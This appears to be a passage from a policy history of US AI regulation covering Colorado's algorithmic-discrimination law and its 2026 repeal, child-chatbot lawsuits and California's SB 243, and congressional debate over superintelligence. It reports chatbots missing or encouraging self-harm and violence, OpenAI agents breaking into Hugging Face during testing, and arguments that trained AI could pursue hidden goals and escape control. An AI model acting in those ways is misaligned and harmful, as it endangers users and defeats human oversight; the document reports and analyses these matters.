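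Its definition of algorithmic discrimination began with "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of race, sex and other characteristics. Eighteen months later, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) used the words "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group". The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, though it probably passed through other bills first. A failed California bill of 2023 had a very similar definition and also used the terms "consequential decision" and "impact assessment". The Gazette reported that Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado Senate's Democratic majority leader, was working with a Connecticut senator on a parallel bill.

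The Blueprint's term "unjustified" allowed a person to object to a disparity because it was unfair, while Colorado's term "unlawful" also required the disparity to break an existing law.

Rodriguez's case for the bill was about bias. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez’s Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence* opened its argument with biased decisions in hiring, housing, finance and health cover. Neither that list nor the law's list of regulated decisions includes bail, sentencing or policing, so both leave out the subject of ProPublica's investigation.

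### What the 2024 law required

Four terms were central to the law. A **consequential decision** was one that materially affected whether a Coloradan got education, employment, a loan or other financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on what terms. A **high-risk system** was any AI system that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. Developers and deployers (the businesses using the systems) had to use **reasonable care** to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. In an **impact assessment**, a deployer recorded the system's purpose, its data, its discrimination risks and what the deployer had done about those risks.

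Take an employer with 200 staff that buys software to score job applications. Under the law it would have had to:

- run a risk management programme modelled on a recognised standard, such as NIST's;
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of any substantial change to the software;
- tell applicants beforehand that it used the software;
- give rejected applicants its main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible;
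- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

If the employer did all this, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general could show otherwise. The act thus turned a moral claim into a compliance procedure. Legislators required evidence that the company had looked for disparities, but did not say how large a disparity was too large or which of the rival measures from the COMPAS dispute to use. The Blueprint had called for companies to publish their assessments whenever possible. The Colorado act instead let the attorney general request them and exempted them from the state's open records law. Rejected applicants could not sue under the act.

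### Two years of second thoughts

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill in May 2024 "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to National Law Review. He objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he preferred a single national rule. Businesses complained about its broad scope, the burden on companies adopting AI and uncertainty about how to comply, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). BSA, the software industry's association, rewrote the text, and its marked-up copy, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), is on the legislature's website.

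Supporters replied with the strong point that, although it was already illegal, people who do not know that software rejected them have little chance of proving discrimination.

Colorado legislators failed to agree on amendments in the spring of 2025. They tried again in a special session that August, but talks broke down over how to divide liability between developers and deployers, and they passed only a postponement of the law to 30 June 2026. Similar bills failed in other states. Connecticut's died in 2024 after a veto threat, and Virginia's governor vetoed one in March 2025.

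### Why fairness splits legislators

Concern about AI's social effects once crossed party lines. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, which was emailed to 7,355 legislators and answered by 129 offices in 44 states. Among those who responded, 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, including 70% of Republicans, and 65% wanted to start regulating immediately. The parties differed on how to respond, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans supporting formal regulation. They also differed on particular uses of AI. For example, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits.

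The researchers then studied five bills that became law, treating the two from Illinois as one case, and examined the testimony and votes to see what divided the parties.

| Law | Problem that supporters stressed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores before trial | Racial bias at first, then secrecy | Unanimous, after sponsors dropped the bias test |
| Illinois 2019, AI in video interviews | Privacy and transparency | Bipartisan |
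| Illinois 2021, amendment requiring data on applicants' race | Bias | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including bias | Passed with some Republican votes |

Idaho's bill, which covered the same kind of tool as COMPAS, originally required proof that a tool was free of bias. When opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to fix, the Republican sponsor argued instead that "we need to see inside the black box". A trade group for bail insurers helped draft and amend the bill. Risk scores threatened these companies, whose business depends on defendants having to post bail, so they had a commercial reason to support regulation.

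Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of partisanship: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which existing policy area the bill gets attached to. The two Colorado cases show why these are hard to separate. The insurance bill set twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups against the insurance industry, with no academics present. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. But that bill also restricted government rather than private business, which Republicans may have found easier to accept.

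The study cannot show that talk of racial bias makes bills fail, because its response rate was under 2%, Republicans were over-represented, and it covered only bills that passed. Its findings do fit the 2024 law fairly well. That law defined the problem as discrimination and imposed formal duties on private business, and all nine of its named sponsors were Democrats.

### The same word, turned round

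On 23 July 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order was also about bias in AI, but it blamed people who tried to correct for bias. Its examples included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that distorts the truth, and listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that developers should not build into models.

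The order regulates only what companies sell to the federal government. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and a supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for removing its model. The order's framing of the issue mattered more than these purchasing rules, because officials could apply it to laws like Colorado's.

The December order claimed that Colorado's ban could force models to give false answers. The mathematics of COMPAS partly supports this complaint. If two groups reoffend at different rates, equalising their false alarm rates requires either a different cut-off for each group or worse predictions. But Colorado's legislators had required reasonable care to avoid disparities that were already unlawful, not equal error rates. The complaint is stronger as an objection to the law's vagueness, since a company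 with no official measure to follow might adjust its scores anyway out of caution.

### What happened in 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block the law as unconstitutional. On 24 April the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the state was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because the law made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups, which officials said would push companies to discriminate, and because it exempted programmes meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. One official said that such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

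Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed the same day not to enforce the law for the time being. Cole reports in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that a federal judge approved both the agreement and the government's intervention within hours and suspended the case's deadlines. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

The legislature then replaced the 2024 law. The House passed the bill 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the 2024 provisions and replaces them with new ones from 1 January 2027. Read literally, the bill left the old duties in law from 30 June until the end of the year. They had no practical effect, because only the attorney general could enforce them, and Weiser confirmed that he would not, according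 to Lowenstein Sandler's client note *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Automated tools that "materially influence" one |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment and risk programme | Yes | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
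| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that find and fix problems themselves | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

The phrase "algorithmic discrimination" does not appear in the new law, and people who suspect discrimination must rely on older civil rights statutes. The new law does help them in one respect, by stating that developers as well as deployers can be liable under those statutes, in proportion to their fault. It also voids contracts in which a developer or deployer shifts liability for its own discrimination to the other. These provisions settled the question over which the 2025 talks had collapsed.

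The lawsuit probably did not cause the repeal. Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* credits many of the new provisions to a task force that Governor Polis had convened and that had met for six months. The task force therefore started around November 2025, before Trump's order and well before xAI sued. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the 2024 law. Federal pressure may have made the law's remaining defenders more willing to compromise.

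No witness opposed the bill outright when a Senate committee heard it on 5 May. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records support from the Colorado branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a disability rights coalition and the state's technology association. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, two labour groups and Consumer Reports wanted amendments. Civil rights groups may have preferred weaker rights that would take effect to stronger ones that kept being postponed. The sponsors now based their case on transparency. People refused a home or a job "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

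Seven Republican senators joined as sponsors, which fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that legislators who are divided over fairness agree on transparency. But a Republican could also vote for the new law simply because they disliked the 2024 law it repealed. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of agreement "pseudo-consensus", in which one side sees a light rule as a first step and the other sees it as a way to prevent stricter ones.

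The disagreement resumed over the attorney general's draft rules. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first duties taking effect, and complained that the state had not estimated compliance costs. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organisations asked for stronger rules. On 20 November the start date was still 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

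## Children and chatbots: testimony from families

The parents who began suing chatbot companies in late 2024 could name the child, the product and the company, and some had read the conversations. The people Colorado's legislators wanted to protect, by contrast, might never learn that software had rejected them. Just under a year after the first lawsuit, California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or fictional characters. By comparison, SB 53 came 28 months after the extinction statement.

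### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, filed the first suit in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which ran the service, along with its two founders and Google. A Texas mother, using the name Jane Doe, sued the same defendants that autumn. Her teenage son survived but needed residential treatment.

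In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had been using ChatGPT. In September the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Character.AI, according to IAPP.

Nhando (2026), in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, finds the same central allegation in four of the cases: the companies recognised signs that a child was in crisis and did not act. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, but that the company neither ended a session nor alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Both statements could be true, and the family argues that the referrals were not enough because he could easily get past them.

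Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. Legislators were acting on allegations supported by his conversations with the chatbot.

### The parents in Washington

On 16 September 2025, Doe, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Their account, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), was very different from the one senators had heard from AI researchers in 2023. It held companies responsible, and accepting it did not require believing that a machine had goals of its own. Hawley said the companies' motive was "profit", and Doe blamed "the chatbot, or really in my mind, the people programming it".

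Doe asked for safety tests and outside certification before companies release AI products to children. She also wanted families to keep the right to go to court. She said Character.AI had forced her case into private arbitration by citing a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Garcia said the company was withholding her son's last messages from her as trade secrets. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

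Two expert witnesses supported the parents. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, described tests of Meta's chatbot that used accounts registered to teenagers. When the testers made obvious references to suicide, the chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five. He asked Congress to limit minors' access to AI companions, require age checks and safety testing, make companies liable for harm to children, and leave states free to make their own rules. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association wanted a ban on chatbots that present themselves as therapists.

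### From lawsuit to law

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Settled in January 2026 |
| 30 January 2025 | State senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243 in California, three months after the suit | See October 2025 |
| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry, about two weeks after the Raines sue | A study, with no new duties for companies |
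| 13 October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243, 27 days after the Senate hearing | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| 28 October 2025 | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act, six weeks after the hearing | Committee approval on 30 April 2026; awaiting a Senate vote in June |
| 29 June 2026 | House of Representatives passes a package on children's online safety | Not yet law in August 2026 |
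| 5 August 2026 | Senate Commerce Committee approves a rival package | Not yet law in August 2026 |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to demand information from companies to study how they tested companion chatbots, limited children's use and warned parents. In the announcement, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson combined concern for children with the race narrative, saying that the United States should also keep its "role as a global leader" in the industry.

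California legislators made the last major changes to SB 243 on 4 September, twelve days before the Senate hearing, so the hearing cannot explain the bill's contents. But Garcia had already been campaigning in Sacramento. She appeared with Padilla at a press conference on 8 July, according to StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots* (2025), and Padilla's office says she testified at several hearings on the bill.

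An analysis of the bill for the state Assembly (California Legislature, 2025) recounts the Florida and Texas cases, mentions Adam Raine's, and quotes the bill's sponsor, Padilla, as saying that the death in Florida had made the danger evident. This is better evidence of influence than a shared phrase because Padilla named the event that had moved him.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the lawsuits. Congress had spent years on bills about children and social media, and Prinstein had testified about the same concerns in 2023, so campaigners and legislators already had proposals such as age checks and parental controls. Some chatbot rules would probably have followed eventually, but probably not a law on suicide protocols within a year.

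### What SB 243 requires

The law covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, video game bots that cannot discuss sensitive or unrelated topics, and certain smart speakers. It has no explicit exemption for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and TechNet, an industry group, complained that the definition still included them.

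The operator, meaning whoever offers the service in California, must:

- tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services;
- report the number of referrals and its protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027.

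If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), answers some of what the parents described and leaves out the rest.

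| What parents described | What SB 243 provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot did not disclose that it was AI | Notices and, for known minors, reminders | Reminders for everyone else |
| Nobody directed the child to help | Crisis referrals | Any duty to alert a parent or end the conversation |
| Sexual messages to a child | For known minors, reasonable measures against sexual images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct | Much sexual role-play in text |
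| A store rating of 12 and over | A warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Age checks |
| Arbitration and a $100 cap | A right to sue | Any ban on arbitration clauses |
| Inadequate testing | Nothing | Tests or audits before release |

The three-hour reminders and the rules on sexual content apply only to a user the operator "knows is a minor." If a 15-year-old registers as a 20-year-old and the operator does not know the user's real age, those protections do not apply, though the crisis protocol still does because it covers all users.

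Legislators added that condition in the September amendments. They also replaced independent audits with companies' own reports. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support, saying the bill now offered "a false sense of protection".

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the products would not hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. He said it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, Newsday (2025) reported. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described both decisions as largely what technology groups had lobbied for. Newsom had also rejected a strong bill on catastrophic risk and signed a weaker one a year later. Bereaved parents were harder to dismiss than researchers with forecasts, but they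 could not persuade him to sign the stricter bill.

### Why this narrative moved quickly

The victims were identifiable, and Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that parents' stories meant that "what was an issue far away came close to home". Senators can doubt an estimate of extinction risk much more easily than they can tell a mother that her evidence is speculative.

The law also recognised this kind of harm already, so legislators did not have to define a new category such as "systemic risk" or decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Courts routinely hear wrongful death claims, and Garcia argued that an adult who had sent her son the same messages would be in prison. She and Doe compared chatbots to cars without seat belts.

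Lawsuits turned some private conversations into public documents that a legislative analyst could quote, but they uncovered less than it may appear. The Raines found Adam's conversations on his phone, so they did not need a judge to obtain them. Garcia was still fighting for her son's final messages a year after she sued, and arbitration kept Doe's case out of public view. A settlement can end a case before the company has to hand over internal records.

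Finally, both parties could support the cause without agreeing about AI. Hawley sees chatbots as an intrusion on the family by large companies, while Durbin, a former trial lawyer, wants victims to be able to sue. By December 2025 the GUARD Act's sponsors ranged from Tom Cotton and Mike Lee on the right to Chris Murphy and Peter Welch on the left (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, 2025). The parties were less united in California, where all seven of SB 243's sponsors were Democrats, although the state Senate passed an earlier version by 28 votes to 5.

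### The exception to preemption

Children's groups helped defeat the federal moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. When President Trump signed his order against state AI laws that December, he told the advisers drafting a preemption law for Congress not to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety. The order's sections on suing states and withholding money contain no such exception. But the administration has since asked Congress to leave state rules on harmful chatbots alone, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

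State legislators had already taken up the subject. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) cites a count of 464 bills in 49 states and the District of Columbia since 2025, though this includes bills on AI in health care. In 2026, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington enacted laws on companion chatbots. New York's legislature went further in June, voting to ban companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Despite the headline, the bill still needed the governor's signature.

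### Two approaches in Congress

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages with more than a birth date typed in by the user. It would fine companies up to $250,000 per offence for chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or encourage them to harm themselves or others. Bereaved parents wrote to committee leaders just before the April vote, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), and some watched senators approve the bill unanimously.

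In April 2026 Ted Cruz, who had tried in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, introduced the CHATBOT Act with the Democrat Brian Schatz and two other senators. The bill would require a parent-managed account for children under 13 and a parent's consent for teenagers. Parents could limit screen time and purchases, and companies could not use minors' data for targeted advertising. The bill does not require age verification, so a child who lies about their age would largely escape its protections.

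Nhando points out that neither bill would require a company to test a chatbot for child safety before release, or to intervene when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. The lack of such testing and intervention was among the main failures the families alleged.

The Senate Commerce Committee included family accounts in the package it approved in August. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that senators also want technology companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, which the House version does not require. The Miami Herald reported that Durbin had warned that large technology companies tend to stop such bills "cold in our tracks on the floor". Unanimous committee votes are therefore weak evidence that a bill will pass.

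### Age checks, speech and loopholes

A company cannot identify which users are children without checking adults too. If it asks for identity documents, it collects sensitive information from everyone, including people who want to discuss their health anonymously. Supporters of age checks reply that a protection for minors means little if any child can avoid it by typing a false birth date. Padilla's follow-up proposal in California, known as Adam's Law, is a possible compromise. It relies on a signal, provided under an earlier state law, that gives the chatbot company only the user's age bracket.

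In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy ineffective rules from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Doe's testimony is a strong reply on parental controls because she had used them and had also limited screen time. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects to making parental controls compulsory. A teenager may have good reasons to keep a conversation from a parent.

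NetChoice, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, argues that age verification violates users' right to access speech. Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety on free speech grounds, so this argument seriously threatens the GUARD Act. Character.AI's defenders also claimed that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, but the judge in Garcia's case had rejected that argument by the time Garcia testified. SB 243 is probably easier to defend than a ban because it mostly requires notices and crisis referrals and doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot.

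The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, says the GUARD Act's definition of a chatbot could keep children from using AI tutors and language-learning tools. TechNet called SB 243's right to sue excessive because a company might be liable for a technical fault that delayed one reminder. But a claimant must show an actual injury from the violation, so a late reminder would not be enough by itself.

Other critics fear that narrow laws will replace general ones. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar bills in six states. Hawaii's bill would require disclosures only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Adults can be harmed as well. In March 2026, a father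 sued Google over his son's death, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan an attack (Axios, *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026).

California's record gives some support to both sides. Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, two weeks before SB 243, so the child-safety law did not displace it. SB 243 also preserves claims under other laws, and legislators soon tried to strengthen it. Adam's Law calls for risk assessments before release and notice to parents, and a related proposal would restore some outside scrutiny through auditing standards, according to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026). However, one of TechNet's objections to a stronger 2026 bill was that it overlapped with SB 243, as a California State Assembly committee noted.

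### What changed in the products

Companies began making changes before any of these laws took effect. After the September hearing, OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies each told NPR that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer (*Their teenage sons died by suicide*, 2025). On 29 October, a day after senators introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would bar minors (Education Week, 2025). The company later described the change more narrowly, as removing open-ended chat for users under 18.

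The company went further than SB 243, which lets minors use companion chatbots, so the new law alone can't explain its decision. The GUARD Act would have required something similar, but the company was also facing several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and the dates don't show which mattered most.

There is less evidence about the effects of SB 243. The first company reports are not due until July 2027, and they will count crisis referrals but not record whether anyone received help. Because legislators removed the audits, the state will depend on the companies' own figures. Repeating Torney's tests would be a better way to check the law's effects.

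## Superintelligence in Washington, 2025 to 2026

On 16 September 2025, three parents told Josh Hawley's subcommittee about chatbot harms that had already happened. The same day, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, and argued that if anyone built it with anything like current methods, everyone would die.

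Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers make AI models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from those numbers. A trained system may therefore pursue goals that only happened to coincide with what its developers rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who use contraception. Engineers can correct such a mismatch in a weak system, but a superintelligence could act on it, and people would be in its way. They think developers will get only one attempt, because tests on systems too weak to escape cannot show how a stronger one will behave.

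Critics, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, disputed that last step. They argued that if AI improves gradually, researchers have a chance to find faults in each generation before the next, and can run experiments on models that had no counterpart in human evolution. The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from weaker systems will still hold for much stronger ones.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called for an international treaty to halt research toward superintelligence and monitor computing power. It suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

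On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. The three laboratory heads who had signed the extinction sentence in 2023 did not sign the statement. The earlier sentence had committed them only to agreeing that a risk deserved attention, while a prohibition would have stopped something their companies were trying to build.

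### A bill from the same season

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's cancelled order, to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that released such a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would look for signs of "loss-of-control" scenarios, among other dangers, and would have about a year to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress. It would also have to suggest ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation.

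The bill requires companies to take part in the tests but does not set a standard that models must meet. A model with alarming results could still go on sale unless Congress acted on them.

The October statement came 23 days after the bill, so it cannot have influenced the original text. The book appeared 13 days before the bill, which left very little time to write one in response, although advance copies had circulated earlier. The shared word "superintelligence" is also weak evidence of influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularized it with a 2014 book of that title. Meta had named a division Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, so the senators could have picked up the word from the companies they wanted to regulate.

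Hawley and Blumenthal had already published a framework in September 2023 for licensing advanced AI through an independent oversight body, after the hearings at which Bengio and Stuart Russell warned of losing control. The 2025 bill looks like a later version of their own idea, with testing in place of a licence. There is no known record of Yudkowsky or Soares taking part in the drafting. The loss-of-control narrative had nonetheless reached a bipartisan federal bill almost unchanged. Biden's order had mentioned systems that evade human control, but not superintelligence.

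### The September warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. On 8 September, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, posted on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), he had left Anthropic after four months to raise the alarm and had given up his equity in the company. Current employees supported him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen within a few years.

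The posts were testimony about what insiders believe, not evidence that they are right. Coxon told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, a comparison many campaigners avoid. But he was hard to dismiss as someone selling a product. Chief executives had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so critics could ask what their companies stood to gain, whereas Coxon had made a personal sacrifice to speak.

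Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Members proposed very different remedies.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch (Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Developers build in a way for a person to shut a system down | A switch works only on copies that the operator still controls |
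| Risk evaluation (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Developers of the largest models submit them for federal testing | No pass mark |
| Ban (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar) | A pause on advanced AI, a ban on superintelligence and a new federal department | Officials must recognise superintelligence before anyone has finished building it |
| Select committee (Ruben Gallego) | Members of both parties study AI in one place | Rules come later, if at all |

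The extinction statement that Lieu signed in 2023 named no remedy, but now he had one. The idea of a kill switch was already familiar, because Russell had proposed one to senators in July 2023 and SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability in California. Lieu and Moran had a bill to point to within three days of Coxon's post, which suggests that they were working on it before he wrote the post and that his warning drew attention to an existing solution.

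The Sanders and Casar plan is the closest match to a campaign text. Sanders announced that they would seek to "ban superintelligence altogether", eleven months after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in its October statement. The institute's proposed prohibition was conditional, but Sanders did not mention conditions. He also had his own reasons to slow the industry. In December 2025 he had called for a moratorium on new data centres, largely because of AI's possible effects on workers and the distribution of wealth. He may therefore have taken the idea of a ban from the institute's statement, but not his motive for seeking one.

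The statement left open how a ban would work in practice. A developer starting a training run does not know exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so a law against superintelligence would need a stand-in such as a compute threshold, which would have the same weaknesses as the one in Biden's order. A limit low enough to be safe would also block useful, harmless systems. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that consequence when they proposed a limit of eight chips. The institute's signatories, who ranged from computer scientists to Bannon, had not had to agree on a limit.

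### Doubts, and four days left

Moran, who had backed the kill-switch bill, also wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This member still supported a select committee, so that staff other than the member's own could learn the subject.

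Others doubted the motives behind such warnings. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. The accusation is somewhat plausible against a company, since a large developer can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. It is less plausible against Coxon, who had given up his shares. It does not apply to a ban at all, because Anthropic would gain nothing from a law that stopped its main line of work.

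None of the proposals passed before the November election. When Solender wrote on 11 September, the House had four days left in session before a six-week recess. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting a broader AI bill. Republicans controlled both chambers, so members who wanted a vote on superintelligence needed help from leaders who did not consider it urgent.

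The select committee was the easiest proposal to support because it required no new regulation. But some members privately disliked it because it might take over their own committees' subjects. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had not decided whether to create one if his party won. House select committees often have no power to send bills to the floor, so even a successful one might have ended with a report that older committees could ignore.

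In the Senate, talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on AI legislation had stalled. Cruz had spent the previous year trying to limit state AI laws, while Klobuchar's main concern in 2023 had been fake election advertising.

Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they could campaign on Republican inaction. Joe Morelle of New York called AI a top priority for "the next Congress" and blamed Republicans for doing nothing. Greg Landsman of Ohio was too hopeful when he called the problem "so straightforward" on the grounds that even the industry wanted regulation. OpenAI had asked for regulation in 2023 and then opposed SB 1047, and members who all wanted "regulation" in September 2026 could not have agreed on whether to test superintelligence, switch it off or forbid it. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window opened while members still backed competing proposals.

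### What six companies signed

The White House moved faster, as it had in 2023. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, and the heads of Google and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

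| Layer | What it requires | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | The company's technical staff |
| Internal check | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | A separate team inside the company |
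| External check | Assess whether the controls work | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Board oversight | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure that problems get fixed | An independent committee of the company's directors |

The last column lists no government agency. The outside auditor reports to the company's own board. The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

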